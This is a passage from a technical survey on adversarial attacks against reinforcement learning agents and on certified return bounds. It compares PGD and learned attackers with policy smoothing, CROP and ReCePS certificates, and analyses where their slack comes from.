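In Freeway, a researcher who used only ordinary PGD would have concluded that the agent lost almost nothing. The true worst case is at most 6.6, so ordinary PGD's attack slack was at least 25.4 points out of 34. These returns are means over five episodes, but the difference is far larger than the variation between episodes. The one-point differences in Pong could be due to chance.

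No attack was always the strongest. In Freeway, the learned attacker did more harm than PGD when both ignored the noise, but PGD did more harm when both took it into account. In RoadRunner, three of the four attacks reduced the score to zero, which must be the true worst case because the score cannot be negative.

These results suggest that a stronger attack might close part of the Highway gap. Sun and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues used ordinary PGD. The Highway gap appeared at high noise levels, where a noise-free frame is the worst guide to the agent's behaviour. The effect could be smaller than in Freeway, though, because Wu and colleagues' agents lack S-DQN's denoising network. That network learned only from noisy frames, so its response to a noise-free frame may be especially misleading.

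The attacks in the table are also much larger than those the smoothing certificates cover. On an 84 × 84 frame, a change of 0.05 in every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 4.2, which is 42 times the smoothing noise of 0.1 used in Freeway. For attacks this large, a smoothing certificate guarantees nothing beyond the lowest possible score. The experiment shows that PGD can be very weak against a smoothed agent, but it doesn't show how weak PGD is at the small budgets where certificates are informative.

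Sun and colleagues also publish certified bounds on the return, but these can't be used to measure the gap because the bounds and the attacked returns come from different policies. They computed the bounds from 1,000 episodes in which the agent acted on a single noisy copy of each frame, while the agents they attacked used a vote over many copies.

### Attackers that learn

PGD chooses each change for its immediate effect on the agent's action. The strongest attack must also account for later steps, because one bad action may lower the return only if another follows it. For a fixed agent, finding that attack is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker sees the true state of the game, its action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. If the attack has a budget for the whole episode, the state also includes the amount left.

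A learned attacker is a neural network trained on this problem. In the "optimal attack", introduced in 2021 with a training method called ATLA, the network directly learns which change to make to each observation. This is difficult for images, where the attacker must choose thousands of pixel values at every step. In PA-AD, from 2022, the network learns only how the agent's action should change, and a gradient step then finds a change to the observation that has this effect.

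Sun and colleagues tested both on the simulated walking robots Hopper and Walker. They trained the agents with PPO, a standard method for continuous actions, and allowed each number in the observation to change by up to 0.075. They also used two attacks that don't require training an attacking policy. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses gradients to change the agent's action as much as possible. The Robust Sarsa attack first estimates how valuable different actions are for the agent, then steers it toward bad ones. The table gives returns scaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the two tasks.

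| Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Optimal attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.870 | 0.595 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| PPO with Zhang and colleagues' defence | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.384 | 0.418 | 0.266 |
| PPO with RADIAL-RL | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.284 | 0.133 | 0.169 |
| PPO with WocaR, another defence | 0.895 | 0.788 | 0.342 | 0.438 | 0.383 |
| Smoothed PPO (S-PPO) | 0.929 | 0.804 | 0.459 | 0.226 | 0.265 |
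| S-PPO trained against a learned attacker | 0.989 | 0.784 | 0.449 | 0.844 | 0.553 |

The MAD attack lowers the returns of the agents with Zhang and colleagues' defence and with RADIAL-RL by only about 5%, while a learned attacker lowers them by 67% and 80% respectively. For the RADIAL-RL agent, the attack slack of MAD was therefore at least 0.495, more than three quarters of its return under MAD. The smoothed agent's return also falls to 0.804 under MAD and 0.226 under the optimal attack.

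Learned attackers can fail too. The last agent in the table kept a return of 0.844 under the learned "optimal" attack but only 0.449 under Robust Sarsa, which does no planning beyond its value estimates. Training an attacker is as unreliable as other reinforcement learning, and a poorly trained attacker makes the agent look robust. Sun and colleagues therefore also list each agent's lowest return over all the attacks, which is the best available upper limit on its true worst-case return. The attack that produces this lowest return varies by agent.

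Adding noise before the gradient step made no significant difference for the PPO agents. Sun and colleagues found that these agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQN agents do. If noise changes an agent's behaviour only a little, a gradient computed without noise should still be a good guide for the attack. This may explain why adding noise helped in Freeway but not with the PPO agents.

As in the Atari experiments, the attack budgets are far larger than smoothing can certify. In Hopper, changing every number in the observation by 0.075 for 1,000 steps gives a combined ℓ2 change of 7.9, about 39 times the smoothing noise. The strongest attacks have thus been tested at budgets where the certified bounds are vacuous, while the published comparisons between bounds and attacked returns use weaker attacks. A direct test would be to train an attacker on one-point Pong or Cartpole within the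 episode budgets used by Kumar and colleagues.

Some newer attacks are designed to be weaker than the worst case. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker so that an agent can still recover a chosen share of the return that the worst attack would remove. This helps training, since an agent learns little from episodes in which it cannot succeed, but it makes returns under these attacks a poor estimate of the worst case.

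### Exact worst cases in small tasks

In a small enough task, one can solve the attacker's problem exactly and measure both kinds of slack. In an invented game with 10 steps, for example, the true observation is 1 at each step, and the agent adds noise with σ = 1. If the noisy reading is positive, the agent makes the right move and earns a point. Otherwise it makes the wrong move and earns nothing. Without an attacker, it earns a point with probability Φ(1) = 0.84 at each step, for a mean return of 8.41.

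Now let the attacker have an episode budget of 1. Its situation depends only on the number of steps left, k, and the remaining budget, b. Let V_k(b) be the lowest mean return it can force from there on. If it pushes the current reading down by d, the agent's chance of a point falls to Φ(1 − d) and the remaining budget falls to √(b² − d²). The lowest possible return therefore satisfies

V_k(b) = min over d from 0 to b of [ Φ(1 − d) + V_{k−1}(√(b² − d²)) ],

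with V₀ = 0. Starting from V₀, one can calculate V₁, then V₂, and so on up to V₁₀. The best attack turns out to push every reading down by the same amount, 1/√10 or about 0.32. Reacting to the agent's moves does not help here, because those moves affect neither later observations nor the remaining budget.

| | Mean return |
|---|---|
| No attack | 8.41 |
| Attack that spends the whole budget on one step | 8.07 |
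| Best attack (the true worst case) | 7.53 |
| Certified bound from policy smoothing | 7.20 |

The certified bound comes from applying Kumar and colleagues' theorem to every possible score, with no allowance for sampling error. The measured gap for the one-step attack is 0.87, of which 0.54 is attack slack and 0.33 is certificate slack.

An attacker that tried to push each reading until the average favoured the wrong move would end up making the one-step attack. The first push takes a change of 1, which uses up the whole budget and still leaves the agent a 50% chance of a point at that step. The best attack lowers the agent's chance of a point from 84% to 75% at each of the 10 steps, without ever making the wrong move more likely than the right one. In total, it does more than twice as much harm as the one-step attack.

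The proportions of the two kinds of slack may differ elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the certificate has no slack, because the reward depends only on the first number in the noisy observation.

Schott and colleagues solve a related problem on a grid small enough for a program to enumerate every position. Their attacker changes how the agent moves rather than what it observes, and the agent adapts its policy to the attack. Their result is therefore not the worst case for a fixed agent under false observations, and they do not compare it with a certificate.

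Cartpole with a single-frame agent seems a feasible next step. Its state has four numbers, so a grid with 50 points for each would have 6.25 million states. For an attacker with a per-step budget, a calculation over 200 steps would require about 1.25 billion updates. An episode budget would multiply this by the number of budget levels. The same calculation is infeasible for the five-frame agent because its input has 20 numbers. Rounding states to a grid introduces errors, so the result would be a close estimate unless a proof also bounded those errors.

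The remaining difficulty is determining which actions an attacker can force at each state. An ordinary attack can confirm that some actions can be forced, and a certificate can rule others out. Solving the attacker's problem with only the confirmed actions would give an upper limit on the true worst-case return, and solving it with every action not yet ruled out would give a lower limit. CROP-LoRE's search already provides the lower limit. Searching the same 10-step Highway tree with only the confirmed actions would show how much of the gap between the certified bound and the return under attack disappears when the attacker plans ahead. Any remaining gap would come from actions that have been neither forced nor ruled out.

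## Why do whole-episode certificates fall below the true worst case?

Policy smoothing computes its bound from the agent's returns without an attacker, the attack budget B and the noise level σ. It doesn't use the rules of the game, so the bound has to hold for every game. Kumar and colleagues prove that the certificates are the best possible "unless restrictive assumptions about the RL game are made" by constructing a game whose true worst case equals the bound. In most other games, the true worst-case return is higher than the bound.

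### A game in which the bound is exact

The constructed game lasts one step. The agent adds noise to its observation and looks only at the first number. If that number is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value, the agent takes an action that earns the full reward. Otherwise it takes an action that earns nothing. Without an attacker, it succeeds with probability p. An attacker who raises the first number by B lowers this probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), which is exactly what the theorem guarantees. With p = 0.95 and B = σ, the success rate falls from 95% to 74%.

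Now suppose the game ignores the agent's action and gives the reward at random with probability 95%. The returns have the same distribution as before, but no attack on the observations can lower them. The certified bound is still 74%, so the certificate slack is 21 percentage points instead of zero. A method that uses only the returns, B and σ must give both games the same bound, and any bound above 74% would be false for the first game.

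The construction also works for games with many possible scores. If the score falls steadily as the first noisy number rises, a single push lowers the probability of reaching each score by the maximum amount. So for any distribution of returns, there is a one-step game in which the bound on the mean return, summed over all score thresholds, is exact.

Long episodes can attain the bound too. Suppose an agent takes 100 noisy readings of the same quantity, averages them and makes one decision. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ/10. An attacker who shifts every reading by B/10 uses a total budget of B and moves the average by B/10, which is B/σ standard deviations, just as in the one-step game. The bound is exact here because a single decision, based on all the readings, determines the entire return.

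### The full game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues report that their method failed on Pong played to 21 points, which has no such single decision. The smoothed agent's certified bound exceeded the undefended agent's return under attack in one-point Pong, but not in the 21-point game.

One proposed explanation is that the theorem allows for a game in which one change to an observation affects all later rewards. In Pong, the ball starts from a new position after each point. Only its momentum and the paddle positions carry over, so a change to one frame has little effect beyond the current point.

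Game length also affects the budget an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker needs a budget of 0.3 to win one point from the undefended agent, which is enough to win one-point Pong. In the full game, a budget of 0.6 wins only four points, because the budget is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Winning all 21 points takes 0.3 × √21, or about 1.4. At a fixed budget, the undefended agent therefore keeps a larger share of its points in a longer game, but the theorem's bound must also hold for a game in which one change affects every point. Certifying the smoothed agent against the larger budget would require about 4.6 times as much noise, and a longer game does not help the agent see the ball through that noise.

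### Twenty-one separate rounds

A simplified game shows how much of the loss this explanation can account for. The game has 21 independent rounds. The agent wins each round with probability 0.95, and its return is the number of rounds it wins. Without an attacker, the mean return is 19.95. The attacker has a budget of B = 2σ for the whole game.

Suppose each round is a copy of the one-step game above. An attacker who splits its budget evenly uses 2σ/√21, or 0.44σ, on each round. This lowers the agent's chance of winning a round to Φ(1.645 − 0.436) = 0.887 and its mean return to 18.6. No uneven split does more harm. Reacting to the outcomes of earlier rounds does not help either, because those outcomes do not affect later rounds or the best way to divide the remaining budget. The true worst-case return is therefore 18.6.

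The whole-game certificate uses the distribution of the number of wins instead. The table gives the seven highest thresholds.

| Rounds won | Probability without an attack | Guaranteed probability at B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.341 | 0.008 |
| at least 20 | 0.717 | 0.077 |
| at least 19 | 0.915 | 0.265 |
| at least 18 | 0.981 | 0.531 |
| at least 17 | 0.997 | 0.765 |
| at least 16 | 0.9996 | 0.908 |
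| at least 15 | 0.99995 | 0.971 |

Adding the guaranteed probabilities for all 21 thresholds gives a certified mean of 17.5. Ignoring the separation between rounds thus costs only 1.1 wins.

The gap is small because the distribution of returns already reflects much of the game's structure. An agent that wins all 21 rounds in 95% of games and loses all 21 in the rest also has a mean return of 19.95, but its certified mean is only 7.6, because a single decision may settle the whole game. With independent rounds, the agent wins fewer than 15 in only about one game in 20,000, and an attacker with a budget of 2σ could not make such results common in any game with this distribution of returns. As a rule of thumb, if the returns follow a bell curve, the certified mean lies B/σ standard deviations below the clean mean. The standard deviation with independent rounds is 1.0, so the certified mean should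 be about 2.0 wins below the clean mean. It is actually 2.4 below, because bad games are further from the mean than good ones.

A round of Pong lasts about 100 frames, so the attacker can also watch how a point develops and save its budget if the agent is about to lose anyway. The guarantee of 18.6 still holds if the attacker commits a share of its budget at the start of each round and never carries the unspent part forward. An attacker that does carry it forward might push the mean below 18.6, but not below 17.5, because the whole-game theorem covers every adaptive attacker.

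### What sampling costs

The figure of 17.5 assumes that the probabilities without an attack are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated from a sample of games. For full Pong, Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which applies the same margin of 0.0136 to every score. If the sampled frequencies in the 21-round example match the true probabilities, the certified mean is 10.6. Sampling therefore lowers the certified mean by 6.9 wins, about six times as much as ignoring the separation between rounds does.

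An agent that never fails in 10,000 games shows this loss on its own, because its certified bound would be 100% of the maximum return at any budget if the probabilities were known exactly. The next table compares DKW with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a single probability. One such interval is enough because an agent that reaches the maximum score also reaches every lower score.

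| Budget | Certified share of the maximum, Clopper–Pearson | Certified share of the maximum, DKW |
|---|---|---|
| B = σ | 99% | 89% |
| B = 2σ | 92% | 58% |
| B = 3σ | 67% | 21% |

After 10,000 perfect games, Clopper–Pearson allows for a true failure rate of at most 0.03%, while DKW allows for 1.36%. Under the smoothing theorem, an attacker with a budget of 2σ could raise a failure rate of 0.03% to about 8%, and one of 1.36% to about 42%.

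Playing more games is an inefficient fix. After a million perfect games, DKW would certify 84% at B = 2σ, less than Clopper–Pearson would with 10,000. A full game of Pong took Kumar and colleagues about four seconds, so playing a million in sequence would take six to eight weeks.

In Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues used a separate Clopper–Pearson interval for each score. Doing the same in the 21-round example gives a certified mean of about 15.7 wins, which recovers 5.1 of the 6.9 wins without any new games. CROP-GRE's percentile bound also avoids the DKW margin. At B = 2σ, its bound on the median is 18 wins when the probabilities are known exactly, and usually still 18 when they are estimated from 10,000 sampled games.

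The choice of estimate may therefore explain much of the failure in full Pong. One-point Pong requires estimating only one probability, while the full game requires one for each possible score, and DKW covers them all with one margin that is far too wide for probabilities near 100%. At B = 2σ, an agent that won all 10,000 games by 21 to 0 would have a certified score of only +3.5 with DKW, but +17.8 with Clopper–Pearson. The effect on the agents that Kumar and colleagues trained depends on how their scores were distributed. Recomputing the bound from the same 10,000 scores would show how large it is.

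### Longer games

Under a per-step budget, the attacker's combined change over H steps grows with √H. This growth weakens the guarantee if all the observations feed into one decision, as in the example with 100 readings. It does not have to in a game of separate rounds, at least if the probabilities are known exactly.

If the number of rounds rises from 21 to 84 and the attacker can still use 0.44σ on each, the total budget doubles to 4σ.

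| Mean number of rounds won | 21 rounds, B = 2σ | 84 rounds, B = 4σ |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 18.6 (89%) | 74.5 (89%) |
| Whole-game bound, exact probabilities | 17.5 (83%) | 69.8 (83%) |
| Same bound, 10,000 games, separate intervals | 15.7 (75%) | 15 (18%) |
| Same bound, 10,000 games, DKW | 10.6 (51%) | 2.7 (3%) |

With exact probabilities, the certified share stays at 83%. The budget doubles relative to σ, but the returns also cluster more tightly around their mean, which nearly offsets the increase. A sample of 10,000 games is too small to confirm this clustering. For example, the bound of 69.8 depends on the probability that the agent loses more than 14 of the 84 rounds, which happens in about one game in 60,000. Even a million games with separate intervals would raise the certified mean to only about 45.

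Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, write that reward certificates worsen with length and become vacuous for long streams of data, and that the tightness results suggest this may be unavoidable in general. They avoid the problem for a narrower class of models, in which each prediction depends only on the last w inputs. If performance at each step is a number between 0 and 1, an attack lowers its average by at most

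w · [2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1],

where ε is the average size of the change to an input. The length of the stream does not appear in this limit. The proof replaces the original inputs with the attacked ones one at a time. Each replacement can change a prediction by no more than the total variation distance between the two noisy inputs, and each input affects at most w predictions.

If each round of the simplified game counts as one input, w is 1 and the average change is at most 0.44σ. The formula then limits the loss to 17% of the rounds, however many there are. For 84 rounds, this guarantees a mean of about 65 wins, or 64 after an allowance for sampling error. The whole-game bound with separate intervals guarantees only 15 wins from the same 10,000 games. When a proof treats the rounds separately, only the average win rate has to be estimated, and 10,000 games are enough for that. Ignoring the game's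 structure therefore weakens the certificate mainly by making it depend on events too rare to measure from a sample of games.

The sliding-window theorem does not yet cover Pong. Its experiments were on detecting spoken keywords and recognising human activities from motion sensors, where a prediction does not affect the next input. In Pong, an agent's move changes its paddle's position and therefore every later frame of the point. Applying the theorem to full Pong would require a proof that the move's influence ends, or nearly ends, with the point. The theorem's limit has also not been proved tight.

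### The constants in CROP-GRE's expectation bound

CROP-GRE's bound on the mean return is weak for a different reason. It uses a constant of 0.80 where 0.40 would be enough, because of how Wu and colleagues limit the rate at which an attack can lower the mean.

Let F be the return of an episode, and let Z be the noise in the direction of the attack, divided by σ, so that Z follows the standard bell curve. As the attacker pushes further in that direction, the mean return changes at a rate of

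E[F · Z] / σ.

The published proof replaces F with the full range, J_max − J_min, and Z with its average absolute value, √(2/π) or about 0.80. But the average of Z itself is zero, so subtracting a constant c from every return leaves the rate unchanged:

E[F · Z] = E[(F − c) · Z].

If c is the midpoint of the range, F − c is at most half the range in absolute value, and the constant falls to 0.40. No smaller constant is possible, because a return that equals J_max when Z is positive and J_min when Z is negative changes at exactly this rate. The original proof also needs to subtract a constant, because the range may not bound F itself. For example, a return that always lies between 99 and 100 has a range of 1. Subtracting J_min is enough to justify 0.80.

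Using the return range from the game's specification also adds slack, because that range can be far wider than the returns an agent can collect. The range for a full game of Pong is 42 points, but at about 80 steps per point, the 500-step experiments leave time for only about six points.

The upper end of the range is easy to lower by counting every return above a chosen cap as equal to the cap. This can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also valid for the true mean. In Pong, a cap of 6 would shrink the range from 42 to 27, and the bound would subtract about a third less. The cap should be chosen using a separate batch of episodes so that the confidence level remains correct. The lower end is harder to raise, because counting low returns as higher would raise the mean. It requires a proof that the return cannot fall below the new value, for example one based on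 a limit on how many points can be scored in 500 steps.

The 21-round example shows how much these choices matter. All the bounds in the next table assume exact probabilities and a budget of 2σ.

| Bound on the mean | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| True worst case | 18.6 |
| Sum over score thresholds | 17.5 |
| Gaussian curve, mean and range only | 7.6 |
| Total variation distance only | 6.0 |
| Straight line, constant of 0.40 | 3.2 |
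| Straight line, constant of 0.80 (CROP-GRE) | −13.6 |

Halving the constant raises the bound from below the lowest possible return to 3.2. Using the whole distribution of returns improves it more, because a bound based only on the mean and the range must also hold for an agent that wins either every round or none.

The row for total variation distance corresponds to the ℓ1 certificate of Li and colleagues, applied to the mean return. At a budget of 2σ, the distance between clean and attacked episodes can reach 0.68. Because the bound uses only this distance, it has to cover the case where the attacker turns the best 68% of games into games with no wins. It even allows for attacked episodes that the rules of the game make impossible.

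Li and colleagues' computation lowers the certificate a little further. They use a small sample of episodes to search for the setting that gives the best bound, then evaluate that bound on a larger sample and subtract a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence. If the search misses the best setting, the certificate is still valid but looser than necessary.

### Which sources of slack are largest?

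The coarse formula is by far the largest source of slack in CROP-GRE's expectation bound. In the 21-round example, it alone turns a useful bound of 17.5 into a vacuous one. For policy smoothing, the largest source is sampling, followed by ignored structure. The table breaks down the certificate slack by source in the two simplified games, measured in rounds won.

| Source of slack in policy smoothing | 21 rounds, B = 2σ | 84 rounds, B = 4σ |
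|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the separation between rounds | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Sampling, with separate intervals | 1.8 | 55 |
| Extra loss from DKW | 5.1 | 12 |

The growth with √H has no separate row in the table because it widens the gap by making the other sources larger. It raises the total sampling loss from 33% of the rounds to 80%, and in CROP-GRE's expectation bound it multiplies a constant that is already too large.

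This order depends on the game. In one-point Pong, the certificate requires estimating only one probability, the agent's chance of winning. If the agent wins 95% of 10,000 games, sampling error lowers its guaranteed win rate at B = 2σ by about one percentage point, from 36% to 35%. If its true worst-case win rate is far higher, nearly all of the gap arises because the certificate ignores the game's structure. The theorem has to cover games in which a few changed moves decide the point, even if the agent could recover from such moves in Pong.

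Existing theory could remove several of these losses. Changing one line of the proof can halve the constant in the expectation bound, although replacing that bound with the sum over score thresholds would be better. Separate intervals can replace DKW when the number of possible scores is small. Both changes require only the stored returns, so researchers could apply them to published experiments without retraining an agent or playing another game. But for long games, most of the sampling loss would remain. Reducing it requires a proof that uses the structure of the game, starting with a limit on how far the effects of one changed observation can spread.

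## Can better bounds or better training narrow the gap?

Researchers can raise a certified bound by proving a tighter bound for an existing agent or by training a new agent for which the same proof method gives a higher bound. Only the tighter proof is sure to narrow the measured gap, because a better-trained agent usually also keeps more of its return under attack.

### Searching all nearby distributions of episodes

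*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general proof for noise-sampled policies. The paper appeared at a 2024 conference as *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. ReCePS limits the size of this change without modeling how the attacker causes it, then finds the lowest mean return among all distributions of episodes within that limit. Many of these distributions could not result from any attack, but the set includes all those that could, so the lowest mean return is a valid lower bound.

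An f-divergence measures the size of the change. If p is the clean distribution of episodes and q the attacked one, it is

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(q/p)],

where q/p is the factor by which the attack changes an episode's probability, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Without an attack the factor is always 1 and the divergence is 0.

The search covers infinitely many distributions, but convex duality reduces it to a choice of two numbers, ν and η. If J is the return and κ the largest permitted divergence, the bound is

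max over ν > 0 and η of ν(η − E_p[f\*(η + κ − J/ν)]),

where f\*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all positive x. The average runs over clean episodes, so nobody has to simulate an attack. Any choice of ν and η gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the highest one. Mu and colleagues choose the two numbers with 1,000 noisy episodes, compute the average from 10,000 new ones and subtract a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

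| Task | σ | Episode budgets tested | Largest budget | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 to 1.0 | 5σ and 2.5σ | policy smoothing |
| Freeway | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0 to 0.4 | 13σ and 8σ | policy smoothing and CROP-GRE's expectation bound |

The results are plotted as curves without printed values. ReCePS gives higher bounds than policy smoothing as the budget grows, especially in Freeway, but the difference shrinks when σ is larger. CROP's bound is far weaker than both, but the comparison uses its expectation bound, which Wu and colleagues themselves consider too loose to use. ReCePS also needs less computation in Cartpole, 0.016 seconds per budget instead of 0.039, though both times are negligible compared with the time needed to play 10,000 episodes.

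### Is ReCePS really tighter than policy smoothing?

The higher bounds are surprising because ReCePS uses only the clean returns, B and σ, and no method limited to this information can validly improve on policy smoothing.

For ℓ2 attacks it uses the hockey-stick divergence, which has an adjustable weight w. A limit on this divergence means that, for every set A of episodes,

q(A) ≤ w · p(A) + h(w),

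where h(w) = Φ(B/2σ − (σ/B) ln w) − w · Φ(−B/2σ − (σ/B) ln w).

Suppose an agent loses 5% of its clean games and B = σ. With w = 2, h(w) is 0.19, so an attacker could raise the losses to at most 29%. The best weight for this outcome, about 3.1, lowers the limit to 26%, which matches policy smoothing's. For an outcome with a clean probability of 20%, the best weight is about 1.4. Imposing the limits for all weights at once would reproduce policy smoothing's bound exactly, so Li and colleagues define the tight version with every weight. ReCePS tunes a single weight for each budget. It can match policy smoothing when only one probability matters, as in one-point Pong, but in general its bound is lower.

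The invented three-point game from the discussion of policy smoothing shows the difference. The agent scores at least 1, 2 and 3 points with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. The last two rows are calculated at 99% confidence, assuming that the sampled frequencies match these probabilities.

| Bound on the mean return | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, exact probabilities | 2.47 | 2.09 | 1.11 |
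| ReCePS with the best weight, exact probabilities | 2.42 | 1.92 | 0.91 |
| Policy smoothing with DKW, 10,000 episodes | 2.38 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| ReCePS with the best weight, 10,000 episodes | 2.33 | 1.81 | 0.75 |

Sampling error cannot reverse the order of the two bounds in this game or any other. Using a single weight gives the same result as capping the returns at some level and applying the Gaussian curve for mean and range. ReCePS therefore averages the probabilities and then lowers the average, while policy smoothing lowers each probability before averaging. Because the guaranteed probability is a convex function of the clean one, policy smoothing gives an equal or higher bound. The sampling margins are the same, since Hoeffding's inequality, which ReCePS uses, and DKW both give a margin of 1.6% of the range for 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence.

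Policy smoothing splits the return into thresholds, which loses no information if there is a threshold for every possible score. Freeway needs only about four. Mu and colleagues argue that the split does lose information, and their proof that ReCePS is at least as tight as policy smoothing applies Jensen's inequality with the probabilities of reaching each threshold as weights. The inequality requires weights that add up to 1, but in the three-point game these probabilities add up to 2.74.

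In Cartpole, the policy-smoothing baseline estimates each of the 200 thresholds separately, which can be slightly worse than DKW for some agents, so a small real gain is possible. The advantage in Freeway needs another explanation, and the treatment of the lowest return is a good candidate.

The dual formula is valid only if η stays below a limit set by the lowest return that any episode could have. The printed algorithm uses the sampled returns. If the code sets the limit from the lowest of these, that amounts to assuming that an attacker can never force a return that did not occur in clean play. Suppose a Freeway agent makes at least three crossings in all 10,000 clean episodes. With that limit, ReCePS would certify about three crossings at any budget, but at a budget of 6σ, a valid bound from these episodes could be no higher than about 0.02 crossings.

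This would also explain the pattern in the results. Mu and colleagues found the largest advantage at large budgets, where a valid bound has little room to improve, and a smaller advantage at higher σ, which they attribute to the larger variance of the returns. But more noise also makes very low returns appear in the sample, which would remove the error. Their code is public, so checking which minimum it uses would settle the question. Until someone does, the narrower gap in their plots is weak evidence of a tighter certificate.

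Policy smoothing is the better choice for observations under Gaussian noise, but ReCePS remains useful as a framework because other divergences can describe other attacks, including attacks on actions.

### The extension to risk-sensitive returns

Li and colleagues apply the same dual to the exponential utility by replacing J with −exp(βJ), where β is negative. Bad episodes then count for more than good ones. The rest works as in ReCePS, with a small sample for choosing ν and η and a larger one for the bound. They rescale the rewards because exp(βJ) would otherwise be too close to zero for large returns.

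Their formula for the hockey-stick limit mistakenly uses ln w/(2B) instead of (σ/B) ln w, which is correct only for σ = 0.5. For any other σ, the printed limit is too low, so it excludes some possible attacks and can make the bound too high. In the three-point game with B = σ = 0.05, it would certify a mean of about 2.63, although the highest valid bound is 2.09. The experiments use σ = 0.05 in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, 0.2 in Cartpole and 0.5 in a machine replacement problem. If the code contains the printed formula, only the machine replacement problem has correct ℓ2 bounds.

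The proof also assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which is harmless for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets but not for norms with p above 2. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by correctly noting that an early change affects everything that follows, but this doesn't show that an attack on the first observation is the worst one. For ℓ2, the theorem of Smith and Thakurta justifies the assumption. It implies that, for an adaptive attack with a combined ℓ2 size of B, every f-divergence between attacked and clean episodes is at most the divergence between two bell curves B/σ apart. A single change of size B to the first observation reaches this maximum.

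For p above 2, the error can be large even when each observation contains few numbers. An ℓp budget of ε spread evenly over N numbers has an ℓ2 size of ε · N^(1/2 − 1/p). A Lunar Lander observation has eight numbers, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. With p = 4, the ℓ2 size is 1.7ε if the attacker can change only the first observation and 9.5ε if it can change all of them. If ε = σ and an outcome has a clean probability of 95%, a bound that covers only the first observation would guarantee a probability of 49% under attack, while a bound that covers the full attack would guarantee a probability close to zero.

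The paper claims to cover all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1, but this problem does not affect its published results for ℓ1 and ℓ2. A correct extension to other norms would find the largest ℓ2 norm that a perturbation within the ℓp budget could have over the whole episode, then use the ℓ2 certificate for that value.

### How much noise?

A better proof of this kind cannot raise a policy-smoothing bound much, so the remaining option is to change the agent. The simplest change is to adjust the smoothing noise σ. More noise masks larger attacks but also makes it harder for the agent to see the game. The next table uses invented win rates for one-point Pong and ignores sampling error. The highest bound for each attack budget is in bold.

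| σ | No attack | B = 0.05 | B = 0.1 | B = 0.2 | B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **99%** | **91%** | 63% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 87% | **74%** | 36% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 72% | 63% | **44%** | 26% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 55% | 50% | 40% | **31%** |

Doubling σ raises the bound if Φ⁻¹ of the win rate falls by less than B/(2σ), where σ is the value before doubling. When σ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, Φ⁻¹ of the win rate falls by 0.80, from 1.64 to 0.84. The bound therefore rises at B = 0.2, where the limit is 1, but falls at B = 0.1, where the limit is 0.5.

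No single agent achieves all the bold values. The defender must choose σ before playing, while the attacker can choose its budget afterwards. Readers who take the highest curve at each budget in a published plot with one curve per σ can therefore overestimate how well smoothing works. Choosing σ by comparing bounds also lowers the confidence in the chosen bound. To keep 95% confidence when picking the best of five values, the defender has to certify each at 99%, which raises the DKW margin for 10,000 episodes from 1.4% to 1.6%.

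A noise-averaged policy can keep its clean return even when more noise shrinks its certified radius. Wu and colleagues found that in Freeway, the RADIAL-RL agent and the two SA-DQN agents kept their clean returns up to σ = 4.0. This is four times the whole range from black to white, but averaging over 10,000 copies removes most of the noise from the Q-values. The certified radii of the SA-DQN agents kept growing with σ, but that of the RADIAL-RL agent peaked at 1.6, at σ = 1.0, and fell at higher noise levels.

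The clean return depends only on which action has the highest average Q-value, while the radius also depends on the size of that action's lead. The radius is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)], so a radius of 1.6 requires a difference of 3.2 between the bracketed terms at σ = 1.0, but only 0.8 at σ = 4.0. At σ = 4.0, the agent's best action still came first, but its lead was much smaller and the difference fell below 0.8.

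The same effect appears in the return certificates. At a per-step budget of 1.5, CROP-LoRE certified one crossing for the RADIAL-RL agent with σ = 1.5 and none with σ = 4.0. Agents without robust training tolerate much less noise. For agents trained normally or with small Gaussian noise, Wu and colleagues put the best σ in Freeway at about 0.1, because larger values quickly lower the clean return and barely increase the radius. They suggest using a larger σ when stronger attacks are expected.

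### Training for a higher bound

For a given B and σ, policy smoothing's bound depends only on the returns the agent earns under noise when there is no attacker. Training can therefore raise the bound only by making the agent score higher, or more consistently, under noise. Even a small improvement can raise it substantially. At B = 2σ, for example, an agent whose win rate under noise rises from 90% to 99% sees its guaranteed win rate rise from 24% to 63%.

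The usual method is to train the agent with the same noise it will face later. CAMP, the training method of Wang and colleagues, adds a second aim, to increase the certified radius, which here means the largest episode budget at which the certified mean return stays above a chosen target. Ordinary gradient training cannot optimise this radius directly, because computing it takes thousands of finished episodes and a numerical search. CAMP replaces it in two steps:

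1. It approximates the radius with the Gaussian-curve formula, which needs only the mean and range of the return. For a fixed target, the radius then grows with the mean return under noise.
2. It attributes losses in the mean return to wrong actions at single steps. The certified radius of an action grows with the lead of the best Q-value over the runner-up, so CAMP trains the network to widen this lead.

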